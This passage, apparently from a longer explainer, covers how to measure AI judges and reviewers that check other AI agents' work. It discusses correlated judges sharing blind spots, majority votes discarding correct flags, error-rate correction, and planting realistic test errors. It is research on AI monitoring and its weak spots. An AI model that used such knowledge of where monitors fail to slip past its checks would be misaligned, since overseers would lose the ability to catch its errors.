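By the same formula, even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the reference answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with ten judges worth about 3.5 votes, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

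The security reviews by Yang and colleagues show the same pattern with flaws that actually occurred. Of the 265 flaws, 23 were missed by all eight models. If the models had missed flaws independently at their observed rates, all eight would be expected to miss fewer than one flaw. The 23 flaws may have been hard to find, the models may have had similar training data, or the AI judge may have been too strict about what counted as a detection. A more elaborate review system from Anthropic found six of the 23.

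In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with a simulated hospital database. Six AI judges reviewed each faulty record and its correct original. The score was the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of originals flagged. The best single judge scored 0.81, and the six together scored about 0.85.

A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the errors, while a majority vote of independent judges with the same hit rates would have caught about 95%. On misreported patient values, such as a wrong laboratory result, individual judges caught 49% on average, but a majority vote caught only 35%. When most judges are likely to miss a flaw, a majority vote tends to discard the few correct flags.

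Adding a different kind of checker, a set of fixed rules, to the majority vote helped much more. It raised detection to 97%, partly because the rules caught every skipped laboratory test. The test somewhat favored the rules, because Ghafouri had used them to select the correct originals, so they could not raise a false alarm on those records.

### Correcting a count for the checker's mistakes

Someone who knows H and F from a separate test can recover the base rate, p, from the share of outputs flagged. The method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. The share flagged is pH + (1 − p)F, and solving for p gives:

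p = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

Ben, the imaginary rater with an H of 15% and an F of 5%, flagged 60 of 1,000 outputs, or 6%. The formula gives (6% − 5%) / (15% − 5%) = 10%, which is the true base rate.

When a rater has low sensitivity, H − F is small, so a small error in F can change the corrected estimate a lot. If Ben's false-alarm rate were really 4%, the estimate would be 18%, and if it were 6%, the estimate would be zero. For Anna, whose H is 80% and F is 10%, an error of one percentage point in F would move the estimate only to about 9% or 11%.

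Farrag used the formula on a panel of three AI judges, who decided whether a review had reported a particular defect. To test the judges, Farrag gave them findings that matched a defect and descriptions of fictitious defects. They recognised 3,362 of 3,384 matching findings (99.3%) and wrongly credited reviews with finding 26 of 2,256 fictitious defects (1.2%). Because the judges made so few mistakes, the correction barely changed the main result. The gap between reviewers with and without the conversation, measured on missing decisions, moved from 32.4 to 32.6 points.

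It mattered more when Farrag compared Google's review tool with a single reviewer. The tool's deficit grew from 5.4 to 7.8 points, because the judges had credited its reports with more of the fictitious defects.

Farrag notes that the correction assumes the judges make mistakes at the same rate on reviewers' own findings as on the test findings. A reviewer's vague complaint may be harder to match to a defect than a sentence written for the test. A judge's error rates can also differ between AI agents' work, so *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a count only where the calibration cases cover the new work, and otherwise reporting a range. It also recommends auditing a random sample, which would let an expert find real flaws in outputs that raters had passed.

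### Making planted errors resemble real ones

Many planted errors are detectable because they contradict something else in the paper. In an example from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a paper's introduction claims a 2.5× speed-up while its results still report 2.25×. A reader can catch this by comparing the two numbers. An author who made a mistake in the underlying measurement would probably report the same wrong number throughout.

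Planted errors should therefore have consistent consequences. After Venkat and Anjali altered a database query, they ran it and had the model write a new answer from the wrong result. Ghafouri started with runs that had passed two separate checks, changed one step and updated the final answer where needed. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero to the end of a decimal, to check that judges weren't just reacting to signs of tampering.

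Real mistakes test reviewers more realistically than invented ones. Yang and colleagues traced known security flaws back to the code changes that introduced them. Where possible, they confirmed each flaw with a test input that triggered it after the change, but not before the change or after the repair. Reviewers saw the whole original change, including edits unrelated to the flaw. Many earlier collections instead used reversals of all or part of the later repair, which concentrates the change on the lines relevant to the flaw.

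The number of errors in each item also affects the hit rate. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one language model caught 70% of flaws when each file contained one, but only 15% when each contained nine. A tester who plants many errors in a few files could therefore underestimate how well raters do on ordinary files. It is better to plant one error per item and leave most items unchanged, so that flaws are about as rare as in the raters' normal work.

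The scoring must also count a hit only when the model describes the actual flaw. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the model flagged a file containing the flaw but described a different problem. Counting those cases as hits would raise H and make the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

### Flaws that nobody can imagine

Suppose a batch also contains 1,000 flaws of a kind that nobody has thought of and no rater can recognise. No one will plant such a flaw, so the measured hit rate stays at 70%. Neither rater will list one, so capture–recapture still gives 30. The bound of 3/H assumes a hit rate that doesn't apply to these flaws. Their hit rate is zero, so the formula gives no upper limit on their number.

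Collections of historical flaws can include flaws that a tester could not invent, but only those that somebody eventually found. People found some of these through their consequences, such as a program crashing or a cancer appearing after a clear mammogram. A flaw that no rater can recognise may have similar consequences, although they may appear too late to prevent the harm.
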